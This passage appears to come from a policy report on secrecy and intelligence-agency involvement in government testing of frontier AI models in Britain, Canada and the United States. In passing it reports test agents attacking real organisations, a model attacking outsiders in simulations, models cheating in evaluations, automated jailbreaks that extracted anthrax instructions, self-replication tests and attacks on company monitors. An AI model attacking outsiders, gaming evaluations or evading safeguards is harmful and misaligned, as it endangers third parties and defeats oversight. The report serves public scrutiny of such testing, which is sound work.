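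Section 20 separately protects commercial secrets, but for most of these the Act allows disclosure when public health, public safety or the environment clearly matters more. Requesters can complain to Canada's Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and then go to the Federal Court. The Act does not cover CIFAR, the charity that runs the academics' research stream. This is therefore the only Canadian stream whose internal papers the public has no direct right to see, although it has the least connection to security. The public can still ask the ministry for its correspondence with CIFAR.

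### Requests the department has refused

Actual refusals to release information by AISI's former department look fairly ordinary. In September 2024 someone asked how AISI was choosing guests for a conference in San Francisco and what the event would cost the public. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), sent a week later, the main guests were to be staff of companies that had signed safety commitments, and most would cover their own costs. The department withheld only the names of individual guests, as personal data.

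DSIT did cite national security when refusing another requester, but on a different subject. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) concerns a request about the 2024 general election, which DSIT partly refused under section 24. DSIT released some of the material during the ICO's investigation, and the ICO did not uphold the complaint. A month later, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) accepted DSIT's refusal to release details of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. DSIT's grounds included commercial interests and the effective conduct of public affairs.

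The Home Office has kept a government evaluation of AI secret without relying on section 23 or any other security exemption. The evaluation tested AI tools for processing asylum applications, a matter of great public interest. In June 2026, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) allowed the department to withhold it because it concerned policy still being developed and contained information given in confidence.

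None of these requests tested how section 23 applies to AISI's own files. Other refusals may have done so without reaching the ICO, because many people do not complain. But critics need an actual example to show that the exemption keeps AISI's research secret, and the obvious way to get one is to request the minutes of AISI's meetings with the NCSC.

### What AISI has published

In its 2023 plan for AISI, DSIT wrote that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations" and that the institute would make its work "available to the world". Three months later AISI lowered expectations, saying it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results.

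Its first large set of results, in May 2024, was a poor start because it withheld the names of the five models tested, all of which were already in public use. AISI (2024) called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Green complied with up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions even without an attack on its safeguards. When AISI used simple attacks on four of the models, they complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. A hospital choosing a chatbot could not tell from the report which product was Green.

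AISI gave no reason for the colours, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI declined to name the models or the companies. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that journalists were left to guess. Classification seems the least likely explanation, because the models were public and AISI had sent each developer its own detailed findings. It is more plausible that AISI wanted to stay on good terms with companies that provided access voluntarily, though a list of the easiest models to break would also have been useful to criminals.

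The practice changed within six months. In November 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published a report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one on OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute later named Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in reports on their hacking abilities. In September 2026 it published the finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations, which was probably unwelcome to OpenAI.

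AISI has also been open about its own mistakes. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that its agents had attacked real organisations, and it named the models responsible. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* dates the incident to 28 July, a week earlier. An institute that used secrecy mainly to protect its reputation would have disclosed the attacks later or not at all.

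AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more mixed. It drew on tests of more than 30 systems over two years and gave the public a useful picture of how fast they were improving. Success rates on tests of self-replication, for example, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But AISI did not set out to compare particular models or developers. It reported that two models released six months apart differed fortyfold in how much expert effort it took to break their safeguards, a comparison that would be much more useful if the models were named. AISI also withheld the details of high-risk tasks, though here it gave a reason, "to prevent misuse".

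AISI has shared many of its tools with outsiders. In 2024 the technology secretary cleared the release of Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, according to *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. AISI has since released dozens of ready-made tests, software for experiments on controlling AI agents, and a benchmark of whether agents can break out of sealed environments. A university can use these to run its own study much as AISI would, but it cannot repeat studies whose questions AISI keeps private.

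The AI Security Institute acknowledges the largest gap itself, writing in its research agenda that "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". It attributed this to the sensitivity of the work, which could mean any of the reasons above. Withholding methods for weapons tests is easy to justify, but it is harder to justify withholding even the general aims of research the public pays for. Adding a sentence on which kind of sensitivity applied would have little downside.

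Secrecy also depends on what an institute studies. In February 2024, before ministers ruled out work on bias, AISI published an experiment on bias in career advice. It told a model about a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time when they were less affluent. AISI could publish the full results without helping attackers. An institute that moves from questions like this to weapons and hacking will publish less of its work even if the secrecy rules stay the same, and critics could fairly count that as an indirect drawback of the narrower remit.

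### A committee waits for a meeting

Parliament can question an institute about things the institute does not publish, but it must first arrange a meeting. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, about a July request for a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the request had gone "unconfirmed until this week", almost two months later. AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. The committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy of the letter to Narayan.

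The letter does not show that secrecy caused the delay, since Byrne gave no cause. The delay may have had ordinary causes, because over those weeks AISI lost its parent department, changed directors and dealt with the most serious incident in its history. The committee's subject was also not especially secret, since AISI had published research on AI and office work that February. Still, AISI has no statute of its own, so its accountability depends heavily on ministers and Parliament, and two months without a confirmed meeting is a failure whatever the reason.

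### What secrecy costs science

Other scientists cannot repeat an experiment without its materials. AISI's tests in May 2024 included more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, and an AI model marked most of the answers. The AI and human markers agreed only moderately on whether an answer was partly right. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.52, against 0.8 between humans, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. AISI deserves credit for publishing this weakness, and it said it had since improved the marker. But nobody outside could re-mark the answers to check the conclusions.

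Outsiders also catch mistakes that insiders share. AISI argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that the science becomes richer as more groups tackle the same problem from different angles. In May 2024, it had announced that it was setting up an external panel to review future publications. Such a panel helps with what AISI publishes, but the secret work needs correction at least as much, because fewer people see it.

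Secrecy also leads to repeated work, and the best-known example comes from GCHQ's own history. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages generally had to share a secret key in advance, which was awkward if they had never met. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding it requires the original primes, and nobody knew how to recover those from a large enough product in a reasonable time. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

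GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method much like Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found essentially the same system as Cocks, which became known as RSA and helped make secure shopping on the internet possible. GCHQ acknowledged its own discoveries only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

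The American researchers spent years finding things that GCHQ already knew. But Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. This is one of the most important uses of the discovery, but GCHQ's small, secret group missed it, and it does not appear in the papers GCHQ later released.

The example is limited as evidence about AISI. The delay was fairly short, about four years between Cocks and RSA, and computers of the early 1970s were too slow to make much use of the method. GCHQ was also withholding its own research, whereas AISI is a civilian institute that publishes a good deal. Most importantly, some of what AISI withholds would mainly help someone hurt people, unlike public-key cryptography, which mainly protects them.

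### The case for withholding details

AISI's biology research shows why it should not publish everything. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who could use frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (presumably with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9). That figure is an important warning to governments and companies, but the best plans would be useful mostly to someone who wanted the virus.

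Developers can usually repair software flaws, so security researchers often tell the developer first, wait for a repair, and then publish. Under that practice, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards should stay secret for weeks or months, whereas instructions for a biological weapon should stay secret indefinitely because people's vulnerability to it can't be repaired in the same way. AISI does discuss some methods of attacking AI safeguards publicly. In February 2026, it introduced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems.

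Withholding the details also does much less harm than withholding the finding. AISI can report how many models it tested, how often it repeated each task and how uncertain the result is while keeping the task private, as it did in much of the trends report. Readers then have to trust that the task measured the right thing, which is a real loss to science but seems worth accepting for weapons research.

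The history of public-key cryptography is also a warning to defenders of secrecy, because outsiders found the same ideas within a few years. Keeping a dangerous method secret may likewise only delay its discovery by others, which is valuable if someone uses the time to strengthen the defences. For AI models, the developer usually does that work. Yet in October 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security. If such a finding is classified and a company's engineers lack the clearance to read it, it won't reach the people best able to fix the model.

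## The United States, where the NSA was given a leading role

In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ and CSE, formal authority over part of the government's testing of frontier models. A week later the press reported that officials had told the government's civilian testing centre to stop publishing its results. Neither GCHQ nor CSE is known to have similar authority over testing, so if a signals agency's involvement makes research narrower and more secret, as critics in Britain say, the effect should be easiest to see in the United States.

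### The order of 2 June 2026

The Federal Register published Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in 2026. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal departments that takes effect without a vote in Congress. Much of this one concerns defending government networks and prosecuting people who hack with AI, and only a short part covers testing models.

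It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. They had 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a standard set of secret tests of models' cyber abilities, and to design a voluntary arrangement for seeing new models early.

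The NSA's director uses the tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Before deciding, the director consults CISA's director, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, a White House official who coordinates cyber policy. The order gives those three officials no veto.

A developer with a nearly finished model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A partner might be a bank that wants to find security holes in its own systems before criminals get a similar tool. The partners may get access well before the public does, so the government's 30 days are counted back from the partners' release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security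 Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

The Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA's separate tasks included issuing binding instructions on defending civilian agencies' networks and helping bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities get AI tools for defence.

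The order covers models based on their cyber ability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall outside the process even if it could help someone make a biological virus, deceived its operators or discriminated against job applicants. The order does not require anyone to publish the threshold, the results or a list of covered models, and it gives developers no way to appeal. It also says that nothing in the section on testing authorises mandatory licensing.

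The civilian testing centre does not appear in the text. Its parent department, Commerce, has only a right to be consulted, and BGR notes that the May draft did not include that right.

### The civilian centre before the order

The centre began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the same initials as the Canadian institute) and changed its priorities. SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, listed the new priorities at the time. The centre became industry's main government contact for testing. It has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity,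 biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The NSA already belonged to a taskforce on AI and national security that the centre had convened before its first renaming. The other members included the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. The NSA was one of many members, and a civilian body chaired the group.

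NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could see a model's full abilities, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The centre could therefore do classified work before the order, so moving the job to the NSA was not necessary for that purpose.

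The centre was not a strong institution, however. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had been pushed out as director after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. The centre gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth of AISI's budget.

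### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing its findings within government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not address the publication of the centre's reports.

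Accounts differ on how much the public lost. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) is almost certainly wrong to describe "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". NIST gave forty as the number of evaluations the centre had completed, and said in the same sentence that these included evaluations of unreleased models.

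The public total was much smaller. At least four reports from before the halt name the models the centre tested. Two were its joint reports with AISI in late 2024, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The other two, from September 2025 and May 2026, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Senator Ted Budd cited them in a letter that June. Four would be about a tenth of the overall total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a single report can cover several models and NIST did not explain how it counted.

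The two reports on American models date from the Biden administration, and the two published after the 2025 renaming cover Chinese models. Judging by this small sample, the centre had mostly stopped publishing named results for American models well before the NSA got its new role.

CAISI also published at least one report after the reported instruction. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July, a month later. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) when it was released, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

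Nothing suggests that normal publication has resumed since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the centre's own page under its newest name still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as news. The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the order, but the 60-day deadline for the testing process and the voluntary framework passed on 1 August. Staff departures and the lack of a permanent director may partly explain the lack of publications, but they cannot explain the instruction in June.

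One result reached the public by another route on 28 October, when the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that an honest chemist or a poisoner might ask them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models, which got around half the answers right, and that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dangerous. Scale publishes such findings but keeps the questions out of models' training data. The government had chosen chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to begin with.

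### A Republican senator's objection

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre continue its work alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". His main argument was that outside researchers and companies build on the centre's findings, and that its public reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

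Budd did not object to the NSA's involvement. He called its expertise critical, wanted it to work with the centre, and sent a copy of the letter to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. He interpreted the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text is less clear. Under the order, the departments are to share assessments "as appropriate", and the decision reserved for the NSA's director seems to be about which models are covered.

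*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, was much more hostile. It argued that the administration was hard to trust with overseeing AI's dangers because it had gutted agencies, held contradictory views on regulating AI and was open to outside interests. These criticisms were about the people running the policy, and most would also have applied to a civilian agency under the same president.

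### The security reasons

The administration's case for secrecy is strongest on cyber attacks. In a summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) pointed to models that can find unknown software flaws by themselves, write working programs to exploit them, and carry out complex operations with little human help. According to the Journal, the example officials had in mind that June was Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had at first given it only to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could look for vulnerabilities. Officials also worried that models could help with biological weapons.

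Suppose the centre found that an unreleased model could break into a common type of hospital server in eight out of ten attempts. If it published the result, criminals would learn of a flaw that thousands of hospitals had yet to repair, and foreign intelligence services would learn which company's model was most worth stealing. Leaving out the server's name would help only partly. If the government published the threshold for a covered model, a developer could tune its model to score just below it. Publishing tests built on the NSA's intelligence might also expose the agency's sources. The administration has not publicly given all these reasons for secrecy, but they are serious, especially in the weeks before a release.

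They justify less secrecy than the government has imposed. AISI, under a director who had come from GCHQ, published a report on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, identifying the model by name. The two allied governments looked at the same family of models and reached very different conclusions about what the public could safely know. The GLM-5.2 assessment also included a summary of cyber ability. Publishing that summary was easier to justify because anyone could already download the model and test it, but the public can also test American models that are on sale, to some extent.

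Dangerous capabilities also don't justify keeping the rules themselves secret. A company would not learn how to attack a hospital from being told that it has 30 days, who will see its model and how to dispute a decision.

### The framework nobody outside may read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public.

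Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of presidential power, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote for the group that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers got them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The complaint called this a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

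Protect Democracy sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, but not the NSA.

By mid-September the science office had released 132 pages in the government's first response, but it had redacted nearly all of them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Kratsios and another senior technology official had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. But on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

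Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the index that came with the refusal, which lists 30 records with 60 pages in all:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---:|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information; internal advice |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal and legal advice |
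| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; commercial confidence |

Most of the pages identify companies' customers, which even a fairly open government might keep confidential. The seven pages of the framework matter more, and the government withheld them in full. It stated that none of the records contained any part it could reasonably separate and release.

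The dates are also odd, because the earliest of the 28 messages is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were apparently already approving early access to a covered model while they were still writing the rules for it.

### What the NSA has done with its role

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that he did not name the companies taking part in the voluntary programme. According to Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, he also did not confirm whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

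"Access" could mean several things. Bennet mentioned using a service that a company hosts, putting a copy of the model inside a government system, and testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba was talking partly about getting better AI for the NSA's own work, and he promised that humans would check that the agency used the models lawfully. He also linked the talks with developers to the White House's voluntary testing plan. An agency that examines models for dangers may therefore also want to use them.

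In December, VandeHei (2026) gave a fuller account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this oversight to a secret regulatory regime, much as Protect Democracy had, but approved of it as "smart, proactive thinking". One episode that summer concerned companies' progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

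VandeHei did not name the rejected models or explain what power the government used to stop them. If he is right, an officially voluntary process has at times worked like a requirement. A company might well agree to a delay it could legally refuse, because it wants government contracts and has other reasons to avoid a fight with the White House.

### How far the comparison goes

In June, the government had used a stronger tool than the order. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the government barred non-citizens from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended Fable 5. Lawfare, which covers national security law, reported in October that the Commerce Department had done this through export controls and that the models returned on 1 July. Commerce, not the NSA, administers export controls, but a developer in talks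 with the NSA knows the government can use them.

Britain and Canada differ from the United States in ways that affect what the comparison can prove:

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals agency's formal role | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Advice and joint projects with AISI | None made public |
| Political direction | White House offices | Ministers, through the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | The industry ministry |
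| Power over a model's release | Voluntary review, backed in practice by export controls | AISI has none | The Canadian institute has none |
| Location of leading developers | Mostly in the country | Mostly abroad, though Google DeepMind is based in London | Mostly abroad, though Cohere is Canadian |
| Signals agency covered by freedom of information law | Yes, with broad exemptions | No | Yes, with exemptions |

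Where the companies are based may matter most. The White House can put pressure on nearly every leading developer, and in autumn 2026 it got American companies to withhold new models from AISI. A British prime minister who wanted GCHQ to approve models before release would have little leverage over most of those companies. But GCHQ's papers have stronger legal protection than the NSA's, so a British version of the American arrangement could be even harder to examine from outside.

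White House direction makes it difficult to blame the NSA for the secrecy. Cairncross, who works for the president, was among those who ordered the halt, and his office refused to release the framework. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this arrangement could lead to findings being softened to suit the technology industry. The grounds for the October refusal are also consistent with White House direction, since they included presidential communications and the 2015 law but apparently not the 1959 statute that allows the NSA to protect information about its own activities.

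No published account reports that the NSA asked for the halt, though it may have done so privately, and the order made it one of the bodies responsible for designing the framework. Trump has since made the White House's role even harder to separate from the NSA's. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, and Clayton's responsibilities include overseeing the NSA. On present evidence, though, the White House imposed the secrecy, and the NSA's classified role made it easier to defend.

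The American case supports critics' concerns about secrecy. After the government made a classified process central to its testing, the civilian centre published less, and outsiders could not read even the rules. The case also supports the claim that a process built around a signals agency will favour cyber attack, because the order makes cyber ability the only criterion for a covered model. But the president chose that criterion, and the Commerce Department had turned the civilian centre towards security a year earlier. Discrimination was missing from the centre's listed priorities before the NSA had any special authority.

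The case provides very little evidence about alignment work, because no public figures show whether the centre had many people working on it before June 2026 or moved them afterwards. The centre's page still features a research post about models cheating in evaluations, which is much the same subject as AISI's study.

The years before the order may be the better comparison for Britain. The NSA was then a member of a group that a civilian institute convened, which is closer to GCHQ's position at AISI than anything in the order. Under that arrangement, the centre published only a few of its evaluations, including two on leading American models.

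## The case that testers need intelligence expertise and clearances

British defenders of GCHQ's involvement do not have to defend anything like the NSA's authority over American testing. They make a more modest claim, that without the agencies a public institute would be bad at testing the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. The government has published parts of the argument in different places, and put together they make a case with four steps:

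1. Some tests need knowledge that the state keeps secret.
2. Intelligence agencies hold that knowledge.
3. Developers will share unreleased models, or models with their safeguards removed, only with testers who can keep them secure.
4. The agencies must therefore take part in the testing.

The claim about secret knowledge goes back to DSIT's 2023 plan, which reserved national security tests for governments. A year later the AI Security Institute made a milder claim, that state-backed evaluators had "unique capability and expertise" to bring secret information into their tests. Under this version, others can also run these tests, but less well.

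A hypothetical test shows the argument at its strongest. A model proposes a way into a water company's control system. A university researcher thinks the method is clumsy and gives it a low score, but an NCSC officer recognises it from an undisclosed attack by a foreign state the year before. Later the model proposes a method that looks brilliant, but the officer knows that every British water company blocked it long ago. Without her, the testers would have missed a real danger and then raised a false alarm. She can explain her judgements only to people with clearance. A developer might also be willing to lend an unreleased model to a government laboratory with guarded premises when it would not lend it to a university.

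How well this works depends on the field, because hacking, weapons and alignment call for very different knowledge.

### A 32-step attack on an imaginary company

AISI's main evidence on cyber attack includes a simulation called "The Last Ones", in which an AI agent has to take over a company's entire computer network. The attack has 32 steps, beginning with finding out what is on the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI built the simulation because its older hacking puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to string together dozens of actions across many machines.

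The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. Since those three attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

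Scores kept rising that spring. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulations, according to the AI Security Institute's list of posts. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reported a 13 May update in which Mythos finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten. Mythos also finished about three in ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that it had failed to finish in April. These appear to be the latest public scores. Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model with a constant 45% chance of success could easily score three one month and six the next. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because in April the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

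The simulation measures whether a model can carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network it has already entered. Nobody actively defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute said it therefore could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. But the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the scores may understate what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

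The NCSC's contribution to this test is hard to find. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the private security firm SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the firm for "designing and building" the simulated networks. AISI's post on Mythos Preview mentions the NCSC only to recommend its advice to organisations and point to a joint post on cyber defence. The NCSC may have commented on the design privately, and AISI's research agenda credits it and several other partners with insight into existing threats. On the public record, the NCSC describes threats before a test and tells organisations how to protect themselves afterwards.

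People with no connection to British intelligence have built similar tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, presents an open set of simulated networks for measuring how well AI systems carry out attacks on their own. It found that frontier systems could exploit real flaws in web software, move through imitation company networks, and alter malicious code to get it past a machine's defences. AISI's simulation had no such defences in April.

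A tester does not need state secrets to find out that a model can take over a poorly defended company. Secrets become useful for judging what that result means for a particular hospital or power station, which depends on its defences and who is trying to get in. AISI plans to build simulations with active monitoring and staff who respond to attacks as they happen. Commercial security firms also know a great deal about such defences, but the NCSC is probably better placed to say how foreign states get around them.

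### Chemical and biological weapons

In May 2026 a reporter watched four AISI experts trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. The Star reported that the model refused at first, and that the team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Checking whether the instructions would work takes a different kind of knowledge from the AI skill needed to get them. The argument for secret knowledge is most convincing here, because published science may leave out the one step that makes a weapon work, and a tester who does not know that step cannot tell whether the model has supplied it.

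In Britain, the people who can judge whether a method for making a chemical or biological weapon is sound are more likely to work for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory than for GCHQ. The laboratory's scientists at Porton Down study these weapons to defend against them. A signals agency might learn from intercepted messages that a group is trying to buy certain equipment, which would help AISI choose realistic scenarios, but it would have no special ability to tell whether the group's method was sound.

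Government documents are consistent with this division. In its plan, DSIT promised that the institute would draw on the "defence and national security community". The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists "defence science agencies" alongside the NCSC as bodies that work closely with AISI. Defenders are therefore right that some of AISI's biologists and chemists need clearances, but this justifies involving defence scientists, with only a small supporting role for GCHQ.

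Much of the work needs no clearance. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI compared models with people who have doctorates on writing laboratory instructions. A university could have produced both studies that AISI published in October 2026. One tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of a freely downloadable protein model would make the model safer. It did, with little damage to the model's other abilities, but further training might undo the effect. The other tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection.

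### What a clearance adds to alignment research

A security clearance adds practically nothing to AISI's theoretical work on honesty, because intercepted messages have no bearing on whether a proof about debate between AI systems is sound. AISI also funds 60 alignment projects by outside researchers, which it would be unlikely to do if the subject required state secrets.

AI companies hold the privileged information that researchers need to test how models behave, including how a developer trained a model, what goes on inside it, and how unreleased versions differ from the public one. The Star reported that AISI's researchers are not told how the top models are trained. GCHQ could not provide this information even if it shared all its files. AISI has had better access when companies have trusted it. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment before release, and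 in July 2026 it published lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use.

Alignment testers have one good reason to hold clearances, which is that governments are starting to use AI models on their own systems, including secret ones. If an intelligence agency used a model to sort intercepted messages, somebody would have to check that it was not hiding or altering any of them, and an uncleared researcher could not read the records. The agency might also provide realistic test material, which matters now that models often recognise artificial tests. But these reasons apply to a few specialised projects, which AISI's published alignment research has hardly covered.

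### Private testers inside the companies

Developers have given some of their closest access to organisations outside government. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

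| | AISI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of body | Part of the British government | Nonprofit | Four private organisations |
| Access | Unreleased models, some with filters switched off | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Limits on publication | State secrets, company confidences and help to attackers | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
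| Use of British state secrets | Yes | None known | None known |

These arrangements suggest that developers also trust testers without an intelligence agency behind them. For alignment, METR may well be better placed than AISI, because its staff can look at how a company works from the inside. In November 2026 METR used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, which AISI could not have done by testing finished models.

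METR's report also shows how private testers depend on the companies they test. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take it on trust, and a company can presumably end an assessment that it invited. DSIT's plan gave a separate argument for public testers, that governments could provide evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". For alignment, this is a better argument than the need for intelligence expertise or clearances.

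Private assessors also cannot do what the NCSC officer did in the water company example. A sensible government would want both kinds of tester. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see American nonprofits as growing competition for AISI.

### Keeping dangerous models secure

Developers have reason to care about a tester's security, because someone who stole an unreleased model without its safeguards could do a lot of harm, and so could a rival who learned what it can do. The AI Security Institute calls itself a "trusted testing partner", and this status lets it switch off developers' filters against cyber misuse.

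Being part of the state did not by itself make the AI Security Institute (AISI) secure. In July 2026, AISI reported that its engineers had used frontier models to find a serious flaw in its own research platform. Later that month, agents under test attacked outsiders.

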